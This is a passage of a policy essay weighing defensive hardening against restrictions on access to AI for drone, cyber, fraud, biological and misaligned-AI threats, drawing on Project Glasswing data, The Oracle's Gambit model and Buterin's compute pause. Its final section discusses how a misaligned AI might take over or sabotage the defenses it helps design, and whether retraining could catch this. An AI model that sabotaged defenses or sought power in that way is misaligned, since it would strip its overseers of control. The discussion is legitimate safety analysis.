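Until recently, only a few American federal agencies had that right. The SAFER SKIES Act, which President Trump signed in December 2025, extended it to state, local, tribal and territorial police and prison authorities. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026) describes the rule that put the law into effect on July 1, 2026. An agency needs one certificate to detect and track drones and another to jam, seize or destroy them. It may use only technology on a federal list, and it has to keep plans and records that federal officials can check. It also needs the Federal Communications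 Commission (FCC) to let it transmit. The FCC granted temporary permission on July 2. That permission lasts 180 days, until the end of December, unless the FCC renews it.

The FBI's training center in Huntsville, Alabama, is the only body that can certify people to bring drones down. By July 2026 it had trained people from 46 agencies, according to *Comments on the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice* (Crenshaw and Roberti, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce. The country has about 18,000 law enforcement agencies, so that is roughly 1 in 400. The Chamber accepts a single curriculum but calls a single training site an unnecessary bottleneck. *Governors Seek Expanded Counter-Drone Training For Law Enforcement* (Walsh, 2026) reports that in October, 29 governors also asked for more training.

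There is real demand for drone defenses. By June 20, officials had recorded more than 600 drones in restricted airspace around American World Cup venues, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Federal Agencies Issue Rule* (2026), though most such flights are probably careless rather than hostile. But CTIA, which represents mobile phone companies, has asked the FCC to begin with a small, carefully monitored trial of jamming, and argues that Congress never exempted local police from the ban on interfering with licensed radio signals. If CTIA is right, a court could take away a power that towns have just received.

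The new law gives no additional authority to the private owners of power stations, stadiums and chemical plants. They can watch for drones, within limits, but have to call the police to stop one. A drone flying at 100 kilometers an hour covers the last two kilometers to its target in 72 seconds.

EU rules cover how people may fly drones, but each country decides who may bring one down. Lithuania's parliament widened its army's power to shoot down drones in September 2025. The next month, the German cabinet approved a bill to let the federal police do the same, because they had lacked clear authority. Private owners generally may not use jammers in Europe either. So at most of the places that might need protection in Europe and the United States, local defenders have to wait for someone with the legal right to act.

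### How local is the defense?

Ukraine has gone furthest in letting ordinary people take part in air defense. DroneXL's *Ukraine is scaling up interceptor drones* (2026) describes a neurologist and a graphic designer learning to fly interceptors at a range north of Kyiv. More than 20 companies make the interceptors, so Russia can't stop production by bombing one factory. But the state buys most of the interceptors, and the military commands the crews and runs the network they use to find out where to look.

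An important part of the system is outside Ukraine. Interceptor pilots chasing jet-powered drones use Starshield, a military satellite service from Elon Musk's company SpaceX. On October 14, 2026, a Ukrainian communications specialist reported that Starshield had stopped working at speeds above about 160 kilometers an hour, according to The Insider's *SpaceX limits StarShield speeds on Starlink terminals used by Ukrainian drones* (2026). That is too slow to catch a jet-powered drone. Soldiers said a month later that the limit was still there. Cook (2026), in *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits*, reports that Musk left responsibility for the service with the US government. Cook also reports that SpaceX denied imposing any restriction and blamed a technical problem, but Zelensky didn't believe that explanation.

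Interception of jets fell less than one might expect, from 77 to about 74 percent in the first weeks, according to the Institute for the Study of War. One reason may be that F-16 fighters, which don't need Starshield, make 40 percent of the kills against jets. Having different kinds of defense helped, as it should when they fail for different reasons. But fighters are very far from local defense. They fire missiles that Ukraine gets from its allies, and Drapatyi says these are in short supply. When the attackers got faster, Ukraine had to rely more on a few expensive machines and on foreign governments.

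### What carries over to other threats

Ukraine's defense became sustainable when it replaced million-dollar missiles with interceptors that cost less than their targets. The clearest lesson for other fields is that defenders such as hospitals and water companies also need protection that stays cheap as attacks multiply. But cheap interceptors don't exist for every weapon. Ukraine stopped only 8 percent of Russian ballistic and hypersonic missiles between September and November 2026, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026), because a $3,000 drone can't catch them.

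The speed of adaptation is also relevant to AI, but it is less reassuring for defenders. Ukraine's lead in the spring lasted only a few months, and regaining it took new designs, factories and training. A government can demand these from its citizens in wartime, but usually not in peacetime.

Defenders have other advantages that are specific to drones. A Shahed takes hours to arrive and is loud, whereas a hacker or a virus may go unnoticed for weeks. Each drone also costs money and can explode only once, while malicious software copies itself for free. Ukraine also gets frequent evidence of how well its defenses work. It stopped more than 4,800 Shahed-type drones in October alone, according to the Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (2026). Its engineers therefore learn within days whether a new interceptor works, but nobody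 can test defenses against an engineered pandemic that way.

Most importantly, each drone does limited harm. A fifth of the jets get through, and Ukraine's losses are terrible. The United Nations counted 95 percent more civilian deaths in October 2026 than a year earlier. Even so, the country keeps functioning. If a fifth of attempts to start a pandemic got through, that would be far too many.

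## Do defenses and access restrictions replace or strengthen each other?

If defenses would let through too many attempts to start a pandemic, governments can also try to reduce the number of people who make one. Most people in the dispute accept some mixture of defenses and access restrictions. How much to spend on each depends on whether more of one makes the other more or less useful.

For harms that simply add up, such as fraud, the expected harm in a year is

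H = N × f × L

where N is the number of attempts, f is the chance that each succeeds and L is the average loss. Restricting access mainly lowers N, and hardening mainly lowers f. Suppose there are 100 attempts a year, each with a 10 percent chance of success and a loss of $1 million. The expected harm is $10 million, and defenses that halve f save $5 million. If a restriction has already halved N, the same defenses save only $2.5 million. At any one moment, then, the two are substitutes, because fewer attackers make each improvement in defense worth less.

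Restriction and hardening can instead strengthen each other when a single success is catastrophic. With 10,000 attempts a year, hardening that lowers f from 1 percent to 0.1 percent still leaves a catastrophe almost certain. With 100 attempts, the same hardening lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 63 percent to about 10 percent. A restriction that stops 99 percent of attempts therefore makes the hardening far more valuable. For small improvements, the two strengthen each other when N × f, the expected number of successes a year, is above 1, and they are substitutes when it is below 1.

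### What a delay is worth

Restrictions mostly delay the spread of a capability, so their value also depends on what defenders do during the delay. If hardening halves an attack's chance of success every six months, a six-month delay cuts that chance to half its original level, and an 18-month delay cuts it to an eighth. If nobody hardens anything, the chance is the same after either delay.

For ordinary crime, delaying attacks is still worth something even if targets don't become harder to attack in the meantime. If attacks would cost $10 million a year, a one-year delay saves $10 million. The delay would save less if targets were becoming harder to attack anyway, so delay and hardening remain partial substitutes.

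Delaying a capability's spread without hardening defenses only postpones an irreversible catastrophe. Suppose attackers make 20 attempts a year once the capability spreads, and each attempt would have a 10 percent chance of success against the defenses in place at the start of the delay. Without hardening, attackers succeed twice a year on average, so a catastrophe within two years of the spread is about 98 percent likely, however long the delay. If hardening keeps halving each attempt's chance of success every six months, the probability of a catastrophe ever happening is 51 percent after a six-month delay and about 17 percent after an 18-month delay. No real defense improves at a steady pace forever, but the example shows why the stopgap reading needs both restriction and hardening.

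Toner's adaptation buffer is the time between a dangerous capability's first appearance and its wide availability. She wants to give defenders more time by postponing wide availability and by forecasting dangerous capabilities, which lets defenders start sooner without restricting anyone. AI companies already run trials that measure how much their models help people make biological weapons. If a trial in January showed that models would be able to guide novices in making them by June, and open-weight models followed in October, defenders would have nine months to prepare instead of four.

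Toner suggests using the time to train the operators of critical infrastructure, plan for recovery from a large cyberattack, stockpile protective equipment and develop vaccines that work against many related viruses. She offers these as illustrations, since she is not an expert in either field.

The buffer can also disappear. Toner warns that someone may invent a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Restricting new models would then give defenders no extra time, because attackers would already have the old ones.

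She thinks the dispute is partly about words. When she questions people who call for nonproliferation, many turn out to want open releases delayed by a year or two so that defenders can adapt. That is close to her own view but sounds very different from keeping a capability out of the wrong hands indefinitely.

### Avoid, defend, remedy

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path from an AI capability to its damage into five steps. Someone develops the capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm leads to wider damage. Restrictions act on the first two steps, while adaptation acts on the other three to reduce the damage from a given level of spread.

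One of their examples is a terrorist group that uses AI to attack critical infrastructure. The last column of the table matches their three kinds of adaptation to the formula for expected harm.

| Adaptation | What it does | Example | Lowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Makes dangerous use harder or riskier | International agreements to track and prosecute attackers | N |
| Defend | Keeps an attempt from causing the initial harm | AI that finds and repairs software flaws | f |
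| Remedy | Limits the damage afterward | Backup power for hospitals, drills for restarting the grid | L |

Adaptation includes more than decentralized defense, since prosecuting attackers in other countries requires governments and treaties. Bernardi and colleagues present the framework as a way to think of possible measures and make no claims about how well each would work. It also helps identify gaps. For example, if one release of a pathogen could kill most people, remedies could do little afterward, so nearly all the protection would have to come from avoidance and defense.

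Bernardi and colleagues argue that adaptation should complement restrictions, not replace them, because restrictions weaken over time and block good uses along with bad ones. A society that has adapted well can allow more of the good uses at the same level of risk. They also want companies to release advanced models in stages, because a slower release gives society more time to adapt.

They compare this with climate policy, which tries both to cut emissions and to prepare for the warming that happens anyway. They cite an estimate that about 27 percent of climate finance goes to adaptation. The comparison is a good argument for doing both, but it makes defense look easier than it is, because attackers, unlike rising seas, search for the weakest defenses and tell each other what they find.

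### Why giving everyone the same model may not help

Releasing a powerful model to everyone may not help defenders, even though it gives both attackers and defenders a better tool. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model of a race over software flaws to show why.

An AI laboratory first decides how long defenders will have its new model before attackers get it. Defenders and attackers then work on the same flaws in weekly rounds. The defender has to find a flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which owners take about nine weeks to install everywhere. The attacker has to find the flaw and write a program that exploits it, and can also work backward from the patch once it ships. Each of these steps except shipping has some chance of succeeding each week, and a better AI model raises that chance.

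A step that succeeds with probability k each week takes 1/k weeks on average. Adding these averages, using the probabilities in *The Oracle's Gambit*, gives the average total time for an attacker who finds the flaw independently and for a defender with the same AI model.

| AI model that both sides use | Attacker has a working exploit | Defender ships a patch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39 weeks | 35 weeks |
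| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 weeks | 13 weeks |
| Mythos Preview | 7 weeks | 10 weeks |

Better models speed up both sides, but the attacker has fewer steps and gains more, and owners still take nine weeks to install the patch. When both sides move from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attacks become about a quarter more frequent. The defender's losses barely fall, from 13.8 to 13.2 on a scale where 1 is the damage from a week of attacks on a flaw that nobody has patched. Landolt and colleagues call this a Red Queen's race, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in place.

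Early access lets defenders finish before attackers instead of after them. If defenders have Mythos Preview while attackers still have Opus 4.6, defenders ship a patch after 10 weeks on average and attackers have an exploit after 12. The defenders' losses fall to 9.5, which is 28 percent less than when both sides have Mythos Preview. Keeping the new model from both sides doesn't give defenders this advantage. In the main example, which involves two software flaws, the best head start is 24 weeks.

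The result depends most on attackers staying a generation behind for the whole period. The game has only one laboratory, so no competitor publishes an equally good model. It also leaves out theft and unauthorized access. In reality, open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by about four months, which is less than 168 days, and outsiders reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. The game treats defenders as a single party that gets the new model immediately, whereas Anthropic gave its model to a small group.

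The weekly probabilities are estimates rather than measurements. Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 play five experts, including a malware specialist and a compliance officer, who estimated them from test results. Early access was still the best choice in 80 to 95 percent of simulations that varied these estimates. But the variation was based on how much the five simulated experts disagreed, so the simulations would miss an error that all five shared, which is a real risk when one AI model plays them all. The best length for the head start is less certain than its benefit. It falls to about 12 weeks when there is only one flaw, and it depends on an assumed cost of delay to the laboratory.

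Other simplifications bias the results in opposite directions. Assuming that the defender can see how far the attacker has got makes defense look too easy, while assuming that the attacker cares only about doing damage, whatever the expense, makes attacks look too common.

Landolt and colleagues also found that the chances of writing and testing a patch had the largest effect on the attacker's success and the defender's losses. A head start therefore helps most if defenders have enough people or tools to repair what they find.

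### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

Project Glasswing is the closest thing to a field test of early access. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by May 22, about six weeks into the program. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, including 400 of high or critical severity.

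Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose maintainers are often volunteers. By May 22, it had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had patched 75 (14 percent).

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number. Maintainers customarily have 90 days before anyone publishes a flaw, and most of that time remained. Some patches appear without a public notice, so Anthropic probably missed a few. Maintainers were also already overloaded, partly by worthless AI-generated reports, and several had asked Anthropic to slow down. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average.

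In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier (2026) called the program "a fantastic PR move", found something "fishy" in the data and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, but gave no evidence for that in the post. His complaint about missing details is stronger, though publishing the details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers. Anthropic partly addresses this complaint by publishing digital fingerprints of many findings in advance, so that outsiders can later check that it did not change them.

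By November, the 90-day periods for the May reports had ended. Openwall (2026) quotes the May totals for flaws of all severities, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November totals.

| Open-source flaws of all severities | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reports patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

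The share of patched flaws doubled, which supports Anthropic's point that May was too early to judge, but the backlog tripled. Over those 164 days, maintainers received about 21 new reports a day and patched about 3 flaws. At that pace, clearing the November backlog would take almost four years even if Anthropic sent no more reports.

Some of the backlog may not need fixing. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, so some may be wrong. Outside firms confirmed 94 percent of the findings they reviewed, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 unreviewed reports and confirmed six as minor, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming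 Findings* (2026).

VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, counts 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, only 15 more than in September. Anthropic's own total is 629 repairs. The ledger may show fewer because it withholds the details of many flaws until their disclosure periods end. VulnCheck also found evidence of attackers exploiting only two of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. The flaws may have been of little use to criminals, or defenders may have fixed the important ones in time.

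The open-source figures also leave out most of the program. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, notes that outsiders can't see the flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, but doesn't give the number they fixed.

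Public records suggest that large companies fixed many software flaws. Microsoft's monthly update fixed 570 flaws in July (Bicer, 2026, *Patch Tuesday July 2026*), compared with a twelve-month average of 93 reported before Glasswing began (Bicer, 2026, *Patch Tuesday March 2026*). Epoch AI found that 21 major organizations together disclosed more than 3.5 times as many serious flaws in June as in their highest month before Mythos Preview was announced. It cautions that more people may simply have been looking for flaws. OpenAI was also helping companies harden their software, so the fixes can't all be attributed to Glasswing.

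The restriction gave defenders a head start, but how much they gained from it depended largely on how many people could write and test patches. Even a weaker model that anyone could buy was very useful to companies, which pay employees to repair their own code. Anthropic reports that companies used one such model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. That is over three times as many as open-source maintainers, who may be volunteers with only an evening a week, patched from Anthropic's reports by November.

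### Do restrictions keep defenders from their tools?

Restricting a model keeps it from some people who would use it for defense. In June, Anthropic announced that it would give access to about 150 organizations beyond the original 50. It expected that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced tools, about a thousand times as many. It gave priority to organizations whose software many others use, and estimated that for most of the new partners, an attack could affect more than 100 million people. This makes good use of the limited places, since one repair can protect every customer who installs it. But those repairs don't help a hospital whose own network has weak passwords or the wrong settings. Even chosen partners can lose access, as they did under the June 2026 directive.

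In October, Anthropic offered vetted security teams wider access at three levels. The Hacker News describes a test of 50 hacking tasks on Claude Opus 5.5:

| Kind of access | Tasks that the safeguards blocked |
|---|---|
| Not vetted | 50 |
| Defense | 46 |
| Authorized testing of networks by simulated attack | 0 |

With the third level of access, the model completed 34 tasks, as many as it did without safeguards. Vetting can therefore give some defenders the model's full ability. The 46 blocked tasks may have resembled attacks more than ordinary defense, so they don't show that the defense level is useless. But a clinic with no security staff is unlikely to apply for any of the three levels.

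Overworked maintainers would benefit more from someone paid to write and test patches than from a better tool for finding flaws, which would mostly add to their backlog. By October, Anthropic had found more than 29,000 possible flaws in open-source software, but people had reviewed only about 6,000, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The service lets projects receive reports without waiting for human review, but Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* recommends it only for projects that can already keep up with reports of serious flaws.

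The objection is strongest for organizations that have skilled staff but no access. A developer can reduce this problem by giving access to more of them after vetting, but that increases the risk that someone misuses or leaks the model.

### Buterin's emergency pause

Buterin has proposed a much blunter way to buy time. If legal liability proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one to two years. He would use it if an AI close to superintelligence showed signs of starting to act in ways that risked a catastrophe.

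Manufacturers would build a security component into industrial AI chips. The chips would run only if they received three signatures every week from major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The same signatures would work for every chip in the world, so nobody could pause a rival's data centers and keep their own running. Laptops and other consumer devices would be exempt. Buterin expects strong resistance to including them later, because a weekly online check would be a nuisance.

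This is central control, even though a leading advocate of decentralization proposed it. It fits his politics because the signers couldn't use it to target anyone in particular. He contrasts it with American export controls, which are based on the assumption that one side is trustworthy and the other isn't. He also expects the system to do developers little harm until someone uses it.

The pause system would still give its operators considerable power. All three bodies have to sign, so any one of them could stop the world's AI data centers by refusing. A pause would also stop defenders' AI, including systems in those data centers that repair software or monitor hospital networks.

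Governments also could not improvise it during a crisis, because it works only on chips that contain the component. Suppose the world's stock of AI computing power doubles every year, every new chip has the component, and older chips keep running. The older chips would still provide 10 percent of the total after about 3.3 years and 1 percent after 6.6 years. Governments would therefore need more than three years of preparation before they could cut computing power by 90 percent, unless they also shut down older data centers.

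Like other controls on chips, a pause works better against AI systems that need enormous data centers than against criminals who run a published model on a few chips. If hardening kept halving the chance of a successful attack every six months, that chance would fall to a sixteenth of its starting level during a two-year pause. The improvement would probably be smaller, because much of the hardening now depends on AI too. Buterin thinks people would work much harder in an emergency, and writes that a year of "wartime mode" could be worth a hundred years of complacent work.

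### Complacency and reckless release

Buterin's remark suggests a general objection to restrictions: people who feel protected may stop preparing. Suppose defenders expect a capability to spread in six months and halve their weakness in that time. If an 18-month restriction makes them work a third as fast, they will still only have halved it when the restriction ends. The extra year would postpone the attacks without leaving anyone better protected. If defenders slowed down by less than that, the longer delay would make them safer.

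Glasswing provides some evidence that restricting access need not make defenders complacent. Large companies repaired more flaws after Anthropic announced that it was withholding Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had also warned them loudly, and in June it predicted that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months. If officials presented an open-ended restriction as a solution, companies might well repair fewer flaws.

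A possible remedy comes from an older model, cited by Landolt and colleagues, in which a coordinator decides how long to keep a software flaw secret. The best policy is a deadline long enough for the software maker to write a patch but short enough to make it hurry. A restriction on AI could likewise come with a public date when defenders should expect it to end. This works for a temporary restriction, but defenders would need some other motivation under the indefinite controls in the case-by-case reading.

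The opposite worry is that developers will use the promise of better defenses to justify releasing a model too early. A developer that waits loses sales, while most of the harm from an early release falls on other people. Landolt and colleagues accept that a laboratory may therefore give defenders a shorter head start than would be best for society.

The timing of Anthropic's releases shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge a decision to release a model. On June 2, the company wrote that it did not yet have safeguards strong enough for a general release of a model like Mythos and that, as far as it knew, no other developer did either. A week later, it released Fable 5 to the public. It may have finished the safeguards in that week, and Fable 5 did block most requests related to hacking, so the release was not obviously reckless. But Anthropic had made release conditional on better safeguards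 rather than on the number of flaws repaired, and in its latest published count, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws.

A developer could instead promise to wait until owners had installed patches for a certain share of the serious flaws it had reported. Anthropic's count of patched flaws can't measure this, because it includes patches that few owners have installed. Someone other than the developer would also have to measure the share. This condition matters most for open-weight models, because a developer can't withdraw them if defenders turn out not to be ready.

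This remedy conflicts with the one for complacency. If a release has to wait until defenders are ready, they have no deadline, and slow ones can postpone it indefinitely. A fixed date gives them a reason to hurry but lets the developer publish even if they aren't ready. A workable rule would probably need two dates. The release would go ahead on the first if defenders were ready. If they weren't, someone other than the developer would decide on the second whether further delay was justified.

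## Which threats could hardening handle without central control?

Anyone who can postpone another company's model release has a form of central control. For some threats, a society may not need that at all. Five tests help to tell which ones, and a yes to any of them favors hardening:

1. Is the damage from each successful attack limited, and can the victims recover?
2. Can defenders stay safe even if the weakest of them does nothing?
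3. Can they put the defense in place before the dangerous capability spreads?
4. Do small attacks teach them enough to improve the defense?
5. Does the defense work without a chokepoint that somebody has to control?

Whether the damage is limited matters most, because defenders who survive an attack can correct their other mistakes afterward. If the answer to any of the other questions is no, it points to a remedy. Defenders who depend on their weakest member need common standards or funding for that member, and defenders who can't finish hardening in time need a delay. A chokepoint needs a controller, but that controller may monitor chemicals or DNA rather than AI models.

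### Fraud and impersonation

Fraud already does a lot of damage through many separate, mostly small scams. Stop Scams Alliance and Gallup's *Americans Lost an Estimated $68 Billion to Scams in 2025* (2026) estimates, from a survey of more than 5,100 people, that about 15 million American adults fell for scams that year. The total loss is about 0.2 percent of the American economy. In 56 percent of the scams the victim lost $500 or less, but the estimated average loss was $5,578 because a few people lost tens of thousands.

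Nobody knows how much of this fraud involves AI. The FBI first counted AI-related scams separately in its 2025 figures, which included 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). That is about 5 percent of the $17.7 billion that Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* says victims reported losing to online fraud. The true share is probably higher, since victims often can't tell that the voice on the phone was artificial.

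The strongest defense against AI-enabled fraud is to delay a suspicious payment and check the request by another route, such as calling the supposed relative back. *AI-Enabled Fraud Is On the Rise* (Jagtiani, Rau and colleagues, 2026) argues that banks now need time to respond before the money is gone more than they need flawless prediction. Suppose a bank following this advice handles a million payments, of which 200 are fraudulent and average $5,578. It holds the riskiest 10,000 for a day, including 120 of the fraudulent ones. If half of those 120 customers realize their mistake in time, they save about $335,000, or about $34 for each honest payment delayed. The delay may be worthwhile even though the bank misses the other 80 fraudulent payments.

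Help Net Security's *The new economics of fraud* reports Visa's finding that losses from enumeration, in which criminals guess card details by automated trial and error, fell by 16 percent in the second half of 2025 compared with a year earlier. Criminals adapted by putting more effort into persuading people to authorize payments themselves. A bank has less reason to interfere with those payments if the customer bears the loss, so a rule making banks liable would help.

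Experts disagree about the trend in scam losses. Biometric Update describes a study that found lower losses, but quotes a warning that the improvement may be temporary because criminals are adopting AI faster than banks, which have more rules to follow. The Dallas Fed, a regional US central bank, says that AI-assisted fraud on a large enough scale could weaken the financial system.

Families and banks can do most of the hardening against scams themselves, mainly because the damage from each scam is limited. A scam can ruin a family, but one person's mistake rarely exposes anyone else, and banks see enough attempts every day to learn which precautions work.

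### Ordinary cybercrime

Ordinary cybercrime here means break-ins for profit, such as ransomware and data theft. In 2025, IC3, the FBI's complaint center, recorded about $1.7 billion in losses from data breaches affecting individuals and organizations. That figure excludes the many attacks that victims never report, and it predates the rise in AI-assisted attacks that British officials noticed in autumn 2026.

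The strongest defense combines automatic updates, separated networks and backups that an intruder can't reach. Backups limit the damage from attacks that get through. If a company can restore its files in two days, losing them is expensive but manageable, though backups can't make stolen medical records private again.

Whether hardening can handle cyberattacks depends on whether defenders can install protection in time. A well-run company can update its computers before criminals have a cheap tool for attacking them. A rural hospital with an old scanner and no technician may still be vulnerable years later. Well-funded organizations therefore need little coordination beyond public information about software flaws, while poorer ones need shared staff and outside funding to pay them.

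It isn't clear that defending against either group requires permanent control of AI models. Criminals have been using old flaws and open-weight models, so restricting the newest model wouldn't stop many current attacks. It could still give software makers time to repair flaws that only the newest model can find.

### Attacks on power or payments everywhere at once

A hostile state or a terrorist group, unlike a criminal gang, might want to shut down as much as possible at once. AI could help them by adapting an attack to hundreds of different networks.

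The best current evidence on the danger is expert opinion. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025, who gave anonymous estimates and could revise them after reading one another's reasons. They put the chance that AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks would cause a catastrophe by 2030 at 21 percent without further precautions by governments and companies, and at 12 percent with cost-effective ones.

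These percentages cover a category that includes biological weapons, so they are not estimates of the risk of a blackout. A "catastrophe" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a comparable loss of something like democracy. WannaCry's actual damage was far below the financial threshold, but the hypothetical worst case that Halstead and Righetti considered would roughly reach it, without necessarily killing many people. Saeri and colleagues also describe the percentages as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies.

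Whether society could recover depends on how many systems fail together. Suppose each of 50 power companies can repair five substations a week. If one company loses 50 substations, its own crews need ten weeks, but with crews from nine neighbors they can finish in one. If all 50 companies lose 50 substations each, none has crews to lend, and every region waits ten weeks.

The strongest defense is therefore to keep regions and companies separate enough that one intruder can't reach them all, and to practice restarting them by hand. Payment systems similarly need protected copies of their records. If attackers altered balances at many banks, the banks would have to agree on which copies to trust before customers could safely use their money.

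Whether hardening can handle attacks on the power grid depends on how well the grid can recover. Each company can protect its own control room, but somebody has to set standards for the connections between companies, run joint drills and stockpile spare equipment. None of that requires control of AI. But Toner concedes that overhauling infrastructure operators' security may be extremely difficult. If it is, a temporary limit on access to dangerous AI capabilities will be more useful, and Hendrycks and his co-authors cite attacks on the power grid as one reason for such a limit.

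### Chemical and non-contagious biological attacks

Poison gas and toxins harm the people they reach but do not keep spreading. Aum Shinrikyo's attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people, so killing a million would take about 77,000 such attacks. Even if each attack were a thousand times as deadly, it would take about 77 of them, giving police and hospitals many chances to respond.

AI could still make these attacks more common by advising people who lack the skill to carry them out. Very few serious attempts are on record, too few to estimate how large the increase would be. Defenders therefore get little practice and have to rely mostly on exercises.

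Filters and antidotes can reduce deaths from a chemical attack, but an attacker can choose a building without filters. The strongest defense is to catch the plot before the attack, when somebody buys unusual materials or a neighbor reports a strange smell. Sellers and police have to cooperate, and the state has to restrict some materials.

These attacks don't justify requiring control of AI itself, because each one would do limited damage. Society could absorb a failure and learn from it, though it would be terrible for the victims. That judgment would change if AI made highly effective attacks easy for thousands of people, because losses would grow faster than anyone could respond.

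### An engineered pandemic

A contagious disease can turn one successful attack into millions of deaths. Clean air, good tests and masks could limit the spread and keep the disaster local if nearly everyone had them. The damage therefore depends largely on whether people have these defenses before the attack.

Toner thought it was already clear that models would be able to help novices make known pathogens. She therefore believed that the adaptation buffer for that capability had begun and that governments should start work at once on defenses, including broad-spectrum antiviral drugs and factories that can quickly increase vaccine production.

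Buterin puts more hope in early detection. An ordinary PCR test copies genetic sequences that its designers already know, so it can miss a new virus. Broader sequencing reads whatever genetic material is in a sample, so it can reveal an unfamiliar one. If infections double every four days, detecting an outbreak at a hundredth of the usual size gives almost four weeks of extra warning. That is enough time to hand out stockpiled masks, but far too little to replace a country's ventilation.

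Hardening cannot yet replace central control for biological threats, mainly because the defenses would not be ready in time. Air-cleaning systems may take years to install, while open-weight models trail closed ones by months. Trials also have not yet shown that cleaner air prevents enough infections. DNA screening helps in the meantime, but the American rule has gaps and is not yet fully in force.

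Some limit on access to AI therefore still seems necessary for the most dangerous biological help, but it need not cover everything a model can do. A developer could let verified biologists ask detailed questions that it blocks for anonymous users, and could delay publishing the weights of a model that gives novices substantial help.

Experts disagree about biological terrorism more than about fraud. Narayanan and Kapoor would restrict dangerous materials rather than models. Leitenberg considered biological terrorism very unlikely, but he wrote before AI could teach laboratory skills. Those who want limits on models have to accept that dangerous capabilities will eventually spread despite them. Opponents of limits have to show that screening and medical defenses would be ready before that happened.

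### Takeover by a misaligned AI

A misaligned AI has aims that differ from those its makers intended. In the worst case, it would permanently take power from people. Toner excludes this danger from her argument. She reasons that societies have often adapted to bad people having powerful tools, but have never had to deal with machines more capable than themselves. The panel in Saeri and colleagues put the chance of a catastrophe from misalignment by 2030 at about 17 percent without new precautions and 9 percent with them.

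Buterin is more hopeful about defense. He argues that an AI attempting a takeover would have to succeed at things defenders can block, such as hacking, spreading disease and persuading people.

He expects software to become very hard to hack in the long run. A program contains a limited number of flaws, and a developer with a good enough AI could find the important ones before release. He argues that a hundred million AI copies would hardly count as superintelligent if they couldn't write secure code. People would still write careless code for games and other unimportant things, but they could insist on much higher standards for the systems that keep them alive.

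His evidence, a trend line for errors per thousand lines of code from an AI-compiled survey, is weak support for such a strong conclusion. The thousands of unrepaired flaws that Anthropic has reported show how far open-source software is from that future, but not that such a future is impossible.

He relies on the clean air and tests already described to defend against disease, and points out that a world with superintelligence could deploy them much faster. If the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest can put filters in buildings. He doesn't expect these defenses to make a biological war safe, but a high chance that an attack would partly fail might be enough to deter an AI that already held a comfortable position.

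To help people resist persuasion, he wants them to have AI assistants that run on their own devices and are loyal to them. An assistant could warn its owner about a manipulative message, as a Taiwanese app already does for suspected scams and rumors. He concedes that equipping everyone in time would be hard, but thinks equipping the politicians, officials and programmers who make the most important decisions would help a great deal.

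Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, shared Kokotajlo's worry that the AIs planning the takeover would also design these defenses and could sabotage them. In the discussion under Kokotajlo's reply, Demski added that a superintelligence would probably find a better attack than any people have listed, so blocking the three known routes might not be enough.

Kokotajlo argued that power may already be concentrated by the time anyone needs the defenses. In his scenario, the leading company uses superior products and political influence to absorb its rivals or drive them out of business, leaving no trustworthy competitor to supply a loyal assistant. He also argued that secure networks would not be enough for a country like France, because it would also face an enormous robot army built by the American and Chinese economies.

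Tom Davidson replied that sabotage is risky for the AI, because if his comparison with human experts' ideas exposed the sabotage, developers could retrain the AI and perhaps remove its bad aims altogether. Kokotajlo compared this to outsiders' attempts to make OpenAI share power. Many people could list reforms the company should adopt, but its failure to adopt them doesn't persuade everyone that its intentions are bad. Lukas Finnveden thought developers have far more power over their AI than this analogy suggests, since only a few campaigners are trying to influence OpenAI. Kokotajlo agreed that things would be different if the whole company distrusted its AI.

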